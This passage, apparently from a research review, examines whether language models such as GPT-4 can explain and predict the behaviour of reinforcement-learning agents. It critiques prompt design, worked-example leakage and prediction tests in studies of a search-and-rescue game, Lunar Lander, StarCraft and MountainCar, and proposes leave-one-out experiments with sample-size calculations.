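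The BabyAI prompt has a different flaw. Its instructions say that the explainer does not know which of five objects the agent is trying to reach. But the worked explanation names the red ball, which is the target throughout this version of the game. A model can therefore name the right object by copying the example, so naming the red ball is no evidence that it has inferred the agent's goal. The leak is the same in all three prompts, so it does not favour Path.

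### Do models copy the explanations they are shown?

Zhang and colleagues seem to have considered this problem in September 2023. They counted how often explanations mentioned each feature of the game, and marked in red the features that also appeared in the prompt's examples. GPT-4 and the human writers tended to emphasise the same features, while template-based explanations often mentioned less helpful ones, such as rooms an agent was not in. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4's explanations were useful.

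The count cannot show whether GPT-4 was copying. Rubble, victims and unexplored rooms matter in the game, so they are likely to appear in any good example and would also appear in good new explanations. To separate the two causes, one would have to change the examples and count again.

The closest thing to that test comes from medicine. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to predict from health records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. The models reasoned either without examples or with five fixed examples in the prompt, written by GPT-5.4, each containing a health history, some reasoning and a final probability. With the examples, the models mentioned cognitive tests in 99% of cases instead of 70%, and neurological signs or delirium in 80% instead of 13%.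 The patients and the models' weights were the same in both conditions, so the examples changed which evidence the models wrote about.

The change was at least partly an improvement. A standard measure of how well the models ranked future patients above healthy people rose from 0.563 to 0.648, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Examples can evidently lead a model to the right evidence. In the rescue game, the two printed examples both point to rubble, so they could lead a model to the wrong evidence whenever the engineer is exploring.

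Models also pick up wording from worked examples. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on mathematics with eight worked examples per prompt. Some prompts paired a wrong answer with a correct one and explained the mistake, some gave both answers without an explanation, and some gave only correct answers. The models' own explanations shared more two-word sequences with those in the worked examples when the prompt included those explanations. The overlap score was 0.152, compared with 0.086 and 0.093 for the other prompts.

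The copied style brought little benefit. Four expert annotators graded 300 of the models' explanations from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The average was 1.01 when the prompt included example explanations, 0.98 when it included only wrong and correct answers, and 0.68 when it included only correct answers. In 88% of the comparisons on mathematical tasks, the models did better without the explanations. For the rescue game, this suggests trying a prompt with no worked explanations, perhaps one that shows what each agent went on to do. This would remove any mistakes the expert made, but an engineer's next few moves are much harder to learn from than a wrong answer to a sum.

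### Which explanations, which examples and in what order

Several controlled studies have measured how much the content of a prompt's examples affects a model's final answers. None graded a model's explanations of another agent or used a leading model from 2026, so they can only suggest how large the effects might be in the rescue game.

Explanations from the same writer may raise accuracy on one task and lower it on another. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) put six worked examples in each prompt and varied who had written the explanations. It used six benchmarks and four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, and ran each test five times. On a task about spotting the sarcastic sentence in a pair, average accuracy was 58.7% without explanations, 55.6% with explanations by the tested model and 81.4% with explanations by o3-mini. On a task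 about whether one sentence follows from another, o3-mini's explanations lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 60.8%, while human explanations left it almost unchanged at 72.6%.

They also attached explanations to the wrong examples, roughly like pairing a Search move with a Rescue explanation. Compared with using matched explanations that had scored well on a faithfulness test, swapping explanations within a benchmark lowered average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.2 percentage points, depending on who had written them. Taking them from a different benchmark lowered it by 7.5 points. The models evidently used the explanations' content but did not depend on it entirely. These drops are also far smaller than the gap between 90% and zero in the ambiguous Search states.

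The choice of examples and their order matter too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models, most of them small open ones and the last GPT-5 nano. For each task they drew ten sets of examples and put every set in ten different orders. If aᵢⱼ is the accuracy with set i in order j, their two measures are:

- Sensitivity to choice = the average over orders j of the standard deviation of aᵢⱼ across sets i
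- Sensitivity to order = the average over sets i of the standard deviation of aᵢⱼ across orders j

Replacing all the examples typically moved accuracy by 2.25 percentage points, and reordering them moved it by 1.97. On tasks where the model had to write out an answer, accuracy was 46% more sensitive to the choice of examples than to their order. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another.

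Li and colleagues used between eight and 28 examples per prompt and balanced the categories in the classification tasks. The rescue prompts had only three examples, so one misleading explanation is a third of the set. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) discusses earlier work suggesting that a set's usefulness depends on its overall composition as well as the quality of each example. If rubble explains two of the three moves, GPT-4 may treat rubble as the usual reason for a move, even if both explanations are correct.

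### Changing the layout

Zhang and colleagues systematically tested only one kind of prompt variation, layout. They applied two alterations from FormatSpread, which varies a prompt's format without changing its meaning, then generated new explanations and had GPT-4o rank them. The results barely changed. For Search agents under one of the new layouts, GPT-4o ranked the Path explanation first for correctness in 50% of cases for GPT-4, 63% for GPT-3.5, 44% for Llama 2 and 67% for Starling. With three explanations to choose from, chance would give 33%.

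Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method is fairly insensitive to format. Other researchers have found that format can have very large effects. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites swings of up to 76 percentage points from changes in spacing, separators and capital letters, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between examples. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of such work, reports a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for one version of Llama 2.

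Two findings suggest that the effects would be smaller in the rescue game. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), based on 140,000 outputs from four models, attributes much of the variation in accuracy to whether a program could extract the answer from the output. A person reading an explanation does not have this problem. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that performance was more consistent with proper instructions than with minimal prompts, and the rescue prompts contain long instructions.

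But the layout test did not change the content of the worked examples. The engineer in room (0, 2) was still looking for rubble in every layout. A ranking is also a weak test of sensitivity, because a change that made all three explanations worse could leave their order unchanged.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair comparison of Path, State and No BR would use the same three cases as worked examples in every prompt. The explanations should have the same wording and refer only to the agent's strategy and target, since a mention of "the set of features" makes no sense next to a map. The researchers could check each explanation against the agent's actual target. The warning about suboptimal decisions should appear in every prompt or in none. The Search example should come from an engineer who is still exploring, and each example in the State prompt should come with sampled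 moves, as the test case does.

Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*, tested four prompting strategies for explaining predictive models, one of which was based on example explanations. Language models identified the most important feature 72.19% of the time on average, but the average does not show how much the example explanations contributed.

An experiment in the rescue game could measure each contribution separately. Combining the three kinds of behaviour data with two sets of examples, with and without the warning, gives 12 prompts. At 20 explanations for each policy and kind of state, graders would have to assess 1,680 explanations, compared with 420 in the original experiment. A smaller test could try all six orders of the three examples. Replacing one of the examples with a case from a policy not under test would also begin to show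 how GPT-4 handles an unseen policy.

It would take much less work to change one sentence of the explanation in the example that the State and No BR prompts share. The engineer could be described as heading for an unexplored room, which fits the map equally well. GPT-4 would then explain the ambiguous states again for both Search and Rescue, giving 80 explanations. If these now favoured Search for both policies, the original example was largely responsible for the apparent preference for Rescue. If they still assumed Rescue, the preference probably came from GPT-4 itself.

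## Tests that withhold the policy or disguise the environment

The most direct way to test whether an explainer can handle an unseen policy is to remove that policy's worked example from the prompt, explain the same cases again and compare the scores. Zhang and colleagues always included an example from each policy in their prompts, and they do not report this test in any of the three versions of their search-and-rescue paper. No follow-up study appears to have run it either. The Pacman and BabyAI experiments are no substitute for this test, because the researchers tested only one kind of behaviour in each.

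The existing grades may allow a weaker test. Half of the 20 explanations in each group were about the medic and half about the engineer, but both printed search-and-rescue examples are about the engineer. If the unprinted examples are too, GPT-4 had to apply what it had learned about the engineer to every medic case. The researchers report only combined scores, but splitting the existing grades by role would show whether explanations of the medic were worse.

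Three other studies come closer to a real test, and each withholds something different. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) had a language model summarise whole policies without giving it any worked explanations. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) hid the name of a well-known game from the explainer. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained an explainer instead of prompting it, then tested it on new runs and new tasks.

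| Study | Worked explanations | New at test time | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | In the prompt, one from each tested policy | States | Strategy right in 18 of 20 ambiguous Search states (Path prompt) |
| Admoni and colleagues | None | The whole policy | Recall 0.84 and precision 0.84 against experts |
| Suntharamoorthy and colleagues | None in the printed prompts | The description of the game | Correctness down for two models, up for one |
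| Yang and colleagues | In the training data, from the tested policy | Runs of the same policy, or tasks | 76.4% in StarCraft, 70.2% on household tasks |

### Summaries written without examples

Admoni and colleagues call their method SySLLM, short for "Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models". It describes an agent's general behaviour instead of explaining a single action:

1. Run the agent through its task many times, usually 50, and record what it observes and does.
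2. Use fixed rules to turn each observation and action into a short piece of text.
3. Give the whole record to GPT-4 Turbo, along with the agent's rewards and a description of the task, and generate ten summaries.
4. Convert each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the ten lists. Keep the summary that is fifth closest to the average.

The researchers chose the fifth because the summaries nearest the average tend to be too general, while those furthest away go into details of particular runs.

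*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the full prompt. The prompt contains no worked explanations, so every policy was unseen in the strict sense. Three of the nine agents played Unlock, a small grid game where the agent must pick up a key and open a door. The goal-directed agent had a wide field of vision and succeeded in 93% of runs. The short-sighted agent saw only a three-by-three area and succeeded in 77%. The third chose its actions at random and never succeeded.

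To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues recruited six experts, all graduate students who had trained such agents. Three experts watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. Recall is the share of an expert's points that also appeared in GPT-4 Turbo's summary, and precision is the share of the summary's points that the experts accepted. A partial match counts as half. Across eight of the agents (the experts did not assess the random agent in Unlock), recall averaged 0.840 and precision 0.839.

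These are good scores for policies that did not appear in any example, but they depend on which expert wrote the reference summary. For the same summary of the goal-directed agent, recall was 0.500 against one expert's summary, 0.643 against another's and 0.917 against the third's.

The instructions probably made the task easier. The experts received nearly the same ones as GPT-4 Turbo, so they were likely to write about the same topics. The researchers also gave the model two strong hints, telling it to comment on the randomness of the agent's actions and to work out the agent's field of vision, which might cover only part of the grid. Random actions and a narrow field of vision were what distinguished two of the Unlock agents from the goal-directed one.

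There is some evidence that GPT-4 Turbo followed these hints even where they did not apply. It wrote that the short-sighted agent's decisions were "heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision", and used the same words about the goal-directed agent, which could see much further. Its summary of the goal-directed agent also refers to 70 episodes, although the researchers recorded 50. The prompt gives 70 as the maximum episode length.

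But GPT-4 Turbo also identified the short-sighted agent's "right-wall method", which was to move forward until it met an obstacle and then turn. The instructions contain no hint of this, so it presumably came from the record of the agent's behaviour.

The random agents are the closest thing in the study to an unexpected policy. In Unlock, GPT-4 Turbo correctly described the random agent's behaviour as unstructured. It did less well in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The researchers print six points from its Crafter summary, which describe a bad player that tries to make tools without the materials and does not learn from its failures. The points leave out that the agent picks its actions at random, and one describes its behaviour as predictable. Yet this summary had the highest precision of all, at 0.929. The experts had only watched a video, and in a survival game a random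 agent looks a lot like an incompetent one.

This resembles GPT-4's mistake with Search agents in the rescue game, where the explanation also treated the behaviour as an attempt at the obvious task. The experts' scores could not reveal the mistake in Crafter because the experts were in the same position as the model.

The researchers also tested whether people could use the summaries to recognise an agent. Each of 192 participants saw a summary of an Unlock agent and tried to pick out that agent from three short videos. Some read a summary by GPT-4 Turbo, and the others watched a video summary made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that selects varied moments in which a wrong action would badly hurt the agent's performance. Both groups did better than the one-in-three rate expected from guessing for all three agents, though the paper shows the percentages only in a bar chart. The differences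 between text and video were not statistically significant (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), but with about 96 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points.

Recognising an agent is also a fairly weak test of whether a summary is true. A reader who learns only that an agent's behaviour is unstructured can pick out the random one, even if the rest of the summary is wrong. None of the Unlock agents had a surprising aim. An agent that visits every square before it touches the key would be a closer counterpart to Search. Repeating the study with such an agent, and without the instructions about randomness and vision, would be much more informative about unseen policies.

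GPT-4 Turbo wrote all of these summaries. The 2026 paper repeats the 2025 version's expert scores for six agents and adds the two Crafter agents, so it is not a replication with a newer model.

### Lunar Lander without its name

An explainer that recognises a famous game can describe what usually goes wrong in it without reading the data. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues tried to detect this with Lunar Lander, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it upright between two markers. They collected 44 failed landings and asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to explain them. The prompts contained the last 50 steps of each run, with the state (as eight numbers), action and reward at each step.

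For the disguised version, the researchers removed the game's name and reversed the representation of the state. GPT-5 then graded the explanations, judging their correctness against a human-written one. One researcher read all the graded explanations and found the grades mostly reliable.

Correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 when the name was missing, but rose for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers show these changes only in plots and describe them as relatively modest. Without the name, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 also wrote more concisely and followed the instructions more closely. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues think these two models were using memorised information about Lunar Lander, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the data.

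That is possible, but the researchers disguised the environment only lightly. Their two changes did not alter actions such as "Fire main engine" or the reward of −100 at the end of a failed landing, so a model that knows Lunar Lander could probably still recognise it. The researchers acknowledge that their changes may not fully suppress prior knowledge.

Another possible explanation for the fall in correctness is that the name helps a model interpret the numbers, for instance by indicating which angles are dangerous close to the ground. A model can use this knowledge without ignoring the data. Another result fits this reading. Across Lunar Lander and a simpler game, Frozen Lake, GPT-5's explanations were more correct with a short prompt than with one that included the game's full documentation, apparently because GPT-5 had already learned the rules and needed only the name.

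A better test would keep the game's name but change how the game works. For example, the researchers could swap the effects of the left and right engines and train a new agent. An explainer that relied on memory would then describe the engines as working in the usual way, which would contradict the recorded angles. If the test only removes the name, an explainer can reach the same correct explanation either by reading the data or by recalling the game.

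The Lunar Lander study withholds information about the environment, not the policy, since all its agents had learned to pursue the usual goal. Doing the same could still be useful in the rescue game, where GPT-4 may favour Rescue because of what it has read about engineers, victims and rubble. If the prompt instead described "agent B" and "object 2", with the same rules and moves, that association would be much weaker. A large drop in GPT-4's preference for Rescue would show that the preference came from the words. If the preference stayed the same, the cause would more likely be the structure of the task or the worked examples.

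### An explainer trained on one policy

Yang and colleagues put information about the policy into the explainer's weights. They do not tell the explainer which action the agent took. It sees only the situation and has to write reasoning from which somebody else could infer the action. Training the explainer, a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, takes several steps:

1. OpenAI's o1-mini writes explanations of recorded decisions, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
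2. The explainer writes new explanations, and three other language models estimate how likely each possible decision is in light of each explanation.
3. A separate model learns to reproduce these estimates, using only explanations from which the other models inferred the right decision.
4. The explainer receives a higher reward when the separate model's estimates give more weight to the agent's actual decision.

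The method uses worked explanations from the same policy that the researchers test. In StarCraft II, a strategy game, all 2,000 recorded runs came from one policy. The researchers used 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. GPT-4o could infer the agent's next action from 76.4% of the trained explainer's texts. It could do so for 58.2% of the texts from an explainer that had only imitated o1-mini's explanations, and for 45.5% of those from o3-mini, a reasoning model that had no training on this policy.

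A second test, in simulated homes, used tasks that were new to the explainer. The researchers trained a near-optimal policy for teams of robots on 59 household tasks, trained the explainer on successful runs from 70% of them and tested it on the rest. The task success rate was 70.2% with the trained explainer and 67.7% with the untrained o3-mini. Only about 18 tasks were left for testing, so the gap amounts to less than one task.

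Training on the policy gave an advantage of 31 percentage points over o3-mini in StarCraft but only 2.5 in the homes. The comparison is not clean, because the two figures use different measures and o3-mini is a different model from the one that Yang and colleagues trained. A plausible reason for the contrast is that a near-optimal household robot does roughly what one would expect, so predictions of sensible behaviour will usually be right. A StarCraft unit with no enemies in sight might go north or east, and the choice depends partly on the particular policy. If so, an unseen policy is a serious problem mainly where the agent's choices are hard to guess from the task.

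The worked explanations seem important for learning such habits. Without the initial imitation stage, the StarCraft score fell from 76.4% to 45.7%, almost equal to the untrained o3-mini's. Yang and colleagues suggest that imitation is needed to produce enough good explanations for the later training.

An explanation that predicts the right action may still give the wrong reasons. In one printed StarCraft example, a unit goes north when no enemy is visible. The explainer predicted east after imitation training alone. After full training it predicted north, and suggested that going north might give the unit a better view or better cover. The printed format of the state data does not include cover. Training had taught the explainer where this agent goes, but the explainer seems to have guessed why.

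Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that their reward model can recover human judgements from the noisier judgements of language models:

W₂(p_flow, p) ≤ ε + L √|A| · |σ − σᵣ|

Here p is the distribution of human judgements and p_flow is the reward model's estimate of it. W₂ measures the distance between the two, ε is the training error, and |A| is the number of possible decisions. σᵣ is the size of the noise in the language models' judgements, and σ is the researchers' estimate of it. L limits how far the reward model can stretch distances. If σ equals σᵣ, only the training error is left.

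The printed proof does not establish this bound, because the researchers treat the distance between the human judgements and their noisy copies as zero but calculate it elsewhere in the paper as √|A| · σᵣ. Putting that term back removes the claimed advantage over methods without this kind of reward model. The measured improvements in accuracy do not depend on the proof. Even a correct proof would not support claims about unseen policies, because it would concern agreement with human judges about explanations of the policy used in training.

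Yang and colleagues train a separate explainer for each policy and do not test any of them on a different policy. Such a test would probably give poor results, since an explainer trained on one agent would tend to attribute that agent's behaviour to the next. A prompted explainer at least receives information about each new agent in its prompt.

### Leaving out one policy at a time

The rescue game is still a good place to run the missing experiment, because its policies are simple and the researchers know the right answers. The experiment needs four prompts, which differ only in the worked examples:

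| Prompt | First example | Second example | Third example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full set | Search | Rescue | Fixed |
| Without Search | Follow | Rescue | Fixed |
| Without Rescue | Search | Follow | Fixed |
| Without Fixed | Search | Rescue | Follow |

Follow is a new policy under which the agent always moves towards its partner. It serves only as a replacement and is never tested. Deleting an example would leave two instead of three, so any change in accuracy could be due to the smaller number. Replacing the Search example with a second Rescue example might strengthen GPT-4's existing tendency to assume Rescue.

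The four prompts should have the same format, length and instructions, and the Search example should show an engineer that is still exploring. The test cases should also be the same with and without the relevant example. For Search and Rescue, they should be ambiguous states.

The main test compares a policy's accuracy with the full set of examples to its accuracy when its own example is missing. If GPT-4 still recognises Search about 90% of the time without a Search example, the decision path is enough to identify the policy. A sharp drop would show that the published score depended on the example. High accuracy on Rescue would be weaker evidence, because Rescue is GPT-4's default. Fixed is perhaps the hardest case, since GPT-4 would have to infer the idea of a set route by itself.

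How many explanations this takes depends on the size of the drop one wants to detect. For two independent groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of explanations per condition, p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.70, p̄ is 0.80, and the calculation is:

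n = (1.96 √0.32 + 0.84 √0.30)² / 0.20² ≈ 61.6

That means 62 explanations per condition. The same formula gives very different numbers for other drops:

| Fall in accuracy | Explanations per condition |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 199 |
| 0.90 to 0.70 | 62 |
| 0.90 to 0.50 | 20 |
| 0.80 to 0.60 | 82 |
| 0.98 to 0.78 | 41 |

A leave-one-out run with 20 explanations per condition, as in the original experiment, would have only about a 35% chance of detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.70, so it could easily have missed a real effect of the examples.

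Using the same states in both conditions can reduce the number needed, because the researchers can compare the two explanations of each state directly. About 37 states are enough if GPT-4 also gets every state it gets wrong with the full set wrong without the example, and about 65 are needed if the errors are unrelated. However, testing three policies at the 5% level gives a 14% chance of at least one false positive, and a Bonferroni correction raises the number of states needed from 62 to 83.

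The states should come from different games, since several moves by one engineer heading for the same room are not independent evidence. The researchers should also spread the cases over several sets of examples, because the effect of a poorly written Follow example could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of leaving out Search. Testing every policy with all four prompts would provide a further check. If explanations of Search agents also got worse when Follow replaced the Rescue example, the replacement itself would be part of the problem.

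The smallest version of the experiment has six conditions, two for each of the three policies. Search and Rescue each need 62 explanations per condition. Fixed needs 82 to detect a drop of the same size because it started from an accuracy of 0.80. The total is 412, slightly fewer than the 420 that Zhang and colleagues graded by hand.

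## Whether an explanation predicts what the agent does next

If a reader can use an explanation to predict the agent's actions, the explanation has probably captured something about the policy. For example, someone who knows that an engineer clears rubble as soon as it finds any can usually say where the engineer will go next. Prediction tests are easy to run, because a program can compare each prediction with what the agent did. They also work when the agent is a trained network and nobody knows why it acts as it does.

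In the search-and-rescue game, some correct predictions came from something other than the explanation, and some true explanations were too vague to predict anything.

### GPT-4 predicts the next move

In November 2023, Zhang and colleagues followed each of GPT-4's explanations with a second prompt, which asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action while reasoning from that explanation. Each cell gives the accuracy for action, then intent (the reason for the action):

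| Policy and state | Path | State | No BR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue, long-term | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
| Rescue, short-term | 0.40 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.75 |
| Search, long-term | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.25 |
| Search, short-term | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.35 |
| Search, ambiguous | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.10 |
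| Fixed | 0.40 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.00 |

With Path prompts, GPT-4 predicted at least 80% of actions in five of the six Search and Rescue groups. The exception was short-term Rescue states, where it predicted 40%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a decision path covers only the conditions behind the current action. If that action clears the rubble, the agent's goal is complete, and the path rarely contains enough information to work out the next action. GPT-4 still gave the right reason for the next action in 75% of these cases, so it often predicted the wrong action but gave the right reason. It may have inferred that the engineer would look for more rubble without being able to tell where the rubble was.

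Search engineers were easier to predict at the same stage, perhaps because an engineer that has just entered one unexplored room usually goes to another, and the exploration checks on the path may show where an unexplored room is.

### The Fixed agent

The Fixed agent is the clearest example that accurate predictions and accurate explanations don't always go together. With State prompts, GPT-4 correctly predicted 65% of the agent's actions (both papers have 60% in the text but 0.65 in their tables) and never gave the right reason. With Path prompts, it identified the strategy in 80% of cases but correctly predicted only 40% of the actions.

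The State result came from the sampled moves. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 had noticed the agent going north and south, and had used the edges of the map to narrow down the options, since an agent in the northernmost row can't go further north. A rough calculation shows how far this would get it. Suppose the agent walks up and down a column of five rooms, so that a round trip takes eight steps. In two of the eight, the agent is at one end and has to turn back. In the other six, a reader who knows only that it goes north or south has an even chance of being right:

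2/8 × 1 + 6/8 × 1/2 = 0.625

That is very close to GPT-4's score. If GPT-4 had also used the fact that the agent keeps going until it reaches the end, it could have predicted every move. The paper doesn't give the exact route, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it fits the paper's description of a model that had learned how often the agent made each move but not why.

The Path score was low because the explanation was too general. Errors in the surrogate tree were not the cause, since the tree for Fixed agreed with the agent every time. "The agent follows a set route and ignores the victims" is true and rules out many wrong explanations, but it does not specify the route. GPT-4 also applied its own explanation inconsistently. It identified the strategy in 80% of cases and the intent in 25%, so in at least 55% of cases it recognised the set route but did not give it as the reason for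 the next move.

For Fixed agents, State prompts predicted the next action more accurately than Path prompts did, but Path prompts received better strategy grades, so next-action accuracy alone is not enough to judge which prompt explains the agent better. False statements are not a reliable guide to which predictions to trust either, since the hallucination rate in these predictions was 0.55 with State prompts and only 0.12 with Path prompts. Across the experiment, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between hallucination and prediction accuracy, though with seven groups of cases and three prompts they could easily have missed a moderate one.

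### Separating the reader from the writer

GPT-4 could use the sampled moves in its prompt when it made the prediction, so the test measures how well it predicts from the whole prompt rather than how much its explanation helps. A cleaner test would give the explanation to a separate reader who has not seen the behaviour data.

In the StarCraft test by Yang and colleagues, a separate reader, GPT-4o, predicts the agent's next action from the explanation, so an explanation could pass simply by naming that action. To check for this, they masked every explicit mention of the action before GPT-4o read the text. Accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points, so GPT-4o was mostly inferring the action from the rest of the explanation. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the policy, even if some of the stated reasons are guesses.

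### Predicting trained agents from their history

Lu and colleagues asked language models to predict an agent's behaviour from a record of its recent steps, without a separate explanation. They used about 2,000 recorded steps from trained agents in seven control tasks. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, none newer than mid-2024.

Each prompt described the task and listed the agent's latest states, actions and rewards. The models then had to reason step by step and answer one of five questions:

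- What will the agent do next?
- Which action did it take between two given states?
- Is a proposed next action right?
- How will the state change after a given action?
- What was the state before a given action?

The models did best in MountainCar, in which an agent has to get a car out of a valley. At each step, it can accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing. The engine changes the car's speed by 0.001 per step and gravity by up to 0.0025, so the car has to build up speed by rocking back and forth. The average accuracy for predicting the next action was 87% for the larger Llama 3, 81% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for the smaller Llama 3, compared with 33% for guessing among the three actions. Lu and colleagues report accuracies above 75%, but the smaller Llama 3's average is below that.

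In Acrobot, where an agent swings a two-part robot arm and again has three possible actions, the same three models averaged 65%, 46% and 45%. All four models did poorly with a robot arm that has to push, slide or lift objects, since each of its actions consists of four numbers. The form of the answer also affected accuracy. In a pendulum-balancing task, the smaller Llama 3 chose the correct force from ten numbered ranges in at most 11% of cases. When it gave the force as a number, which the researchers then sorted into the same ranges, it was right in up to 48% of cases.

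A longer history helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off, and accuracy sometimes fell. This table gives the number of past steps with which each model did best, judged on four of the questions together:

| Model | MountainCar | Acrobot | Pendulum | LunarLander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 3 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
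| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the models struggled with too much data. Another possibility is that the models hardly needed the agent's history because they were working out the best action, which requires only the current state and the rules. A model inferring the agent's policy should benefit from seeing more of its past steps, but GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, never did best with more than two.

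### Has the model read the policy or guessed the best action?

The agents in this study had learned to solve their tasks, so most of their actions were good. The prompt also described the agent as "optimally trained". A model could therefore score well by predicting the action it would take itself.

Accuracy in MountainCar and Acrobot dropped significantly when the researchers removed the task description but left the numbers in the history unchanged. At the end of a MountainCar run, the agent keeps accelerating right to reach the flag. GPT-3.5 kept predicting that it would accelerate left to avoid overshooting, even though overshooting carries no penalty in this game, and a longer history did not correct the mistake. But GPT-3.5 did make some use of the history. At some earlier steps, such as those around step 40, its prediction was wrong without any history and right with more than one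 past step.

Lu and colleagues examined this by asking the model whether a proposed action was right. They scored its verdicts on 50 steps of MountainCar automatically, by comparing them with what the agent had done, and manually, by having a human reviewer judge them.

| Model | Manual | Automatic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 40% | 52% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 67% | 65% |
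| GPT-4o | 85% | 81% |

GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3 score higher under manual scoring, which could mean that stronger models' answers reflect what a good agent should do rather than what this agent does. The researchers suggest this too, but they found no significant difference between the two ways of scoring (p = 0.45) and conclude that the agent's behaviour was close to optimal, or at least acceptable to the reviewer. A paired test on the four rows of the table gives that p-value, and four pairs are far too few to show that the two scores agree.

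The wording of the question is a bigger problem. It encouraged the model to look for "flawed or suboptimal" actions, and so to judge whether the action was good. The automatic score treats the answer as a prediction of whether the agent would take that action. The two are equivalent if the agent is optimal, but with a bad agent, a model could judge the action correctly and still be wrong about whether the agent would take it.

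The reasoning behind a verdict could also be poor without affecting the score. In the same 50 steps, the smaller Llama 3 made 30 mistakes about the task and 25 mathematical mistakes, such as reading a position of −0.5729 as 0.5729. Lu and colleagues note that the mathematical mistakes rarely made the final decision much worse.

### A deliberately poor driver

A small example shows why good agents make bad test cases. Let q be the share of steps in which the agent takes the action that the model thinks is best, and r the accuracy of a prediction based on the agent's actual policy. If the model relies on the policy in a share λ of cases and guesses the best action in the rest, its expected accuracy A is:

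A = λr + (1 − λ)q

This assumes that the two kinds of case are equally hard. Suppose one MountainCar agent is nearly optimal, taking the best action in 95% of steps, and another always accelerates right. The engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the second car rocks back and forth in the valley forever. The sensible way to build up speed is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. This car moves right about half the time, so q is about 0.5. Suppose also that a reader who knows either policy predicts it perfectly, so r = 1.

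| Share of cases in which the model uses the policy (λ) | Accuracy, near-optimal agent | Accuracy, always accelerates right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

When the agent is near-optimal, a model with no information about the policy scores 95%, and a hundred predictions would not reliably distinguish this model from one that uses the policy half the time. The difference is obvious when the agent drives badly.

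It is still not an ideal test, because a model could predict this agent perfectly by repeating its last action. Doing so probably also works quite well for a good MountainCar agent, which often accelerates in one direction for many steps in a row. An agent that always accelerates against the car's motion would rule out both shortcuts, because guessing the best action would nearly always fail and repeating the last action would fail whenever the car turned round.

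The rescue game shows the same effect. GPT-4 did not expect the Search policy, although it is not a bad one. In ambiguous Rescue states, GPT-4 predicted the next action in 17 of 20 cases with Path prompts and in 16 with each of the others. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only Rescue agents in such states, the decision path would have looked almost useless. In ambiguous Search states, GPT-4 was correct in 18 of 20 cases with Path, one with State and six with No BR. Always predicting the Rescue action would average 50% over the two policies, because the next action in an ambiguous state depends on the policy. State prompts averaged 42.5%, No BR 55% and Path 87.5%. This is the strongest prediction result in the experiment, although GPT-4 had seen a worked example of Search.

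Language models seem to make a similar assumption about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) compared predictions from models including GPT-4o with a large set of human decisions, and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people made. An explainer that makes this assumption will appear most accurate on agents that act rationally.

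### Changing the input

Another way to test an explanation is to change something it mentions. If the engineer is going east because there is rubble there, moving the rubble should change where the engineer goes. This kind of test measures what researchers call counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps somebody predict behaviour on altered inputs.

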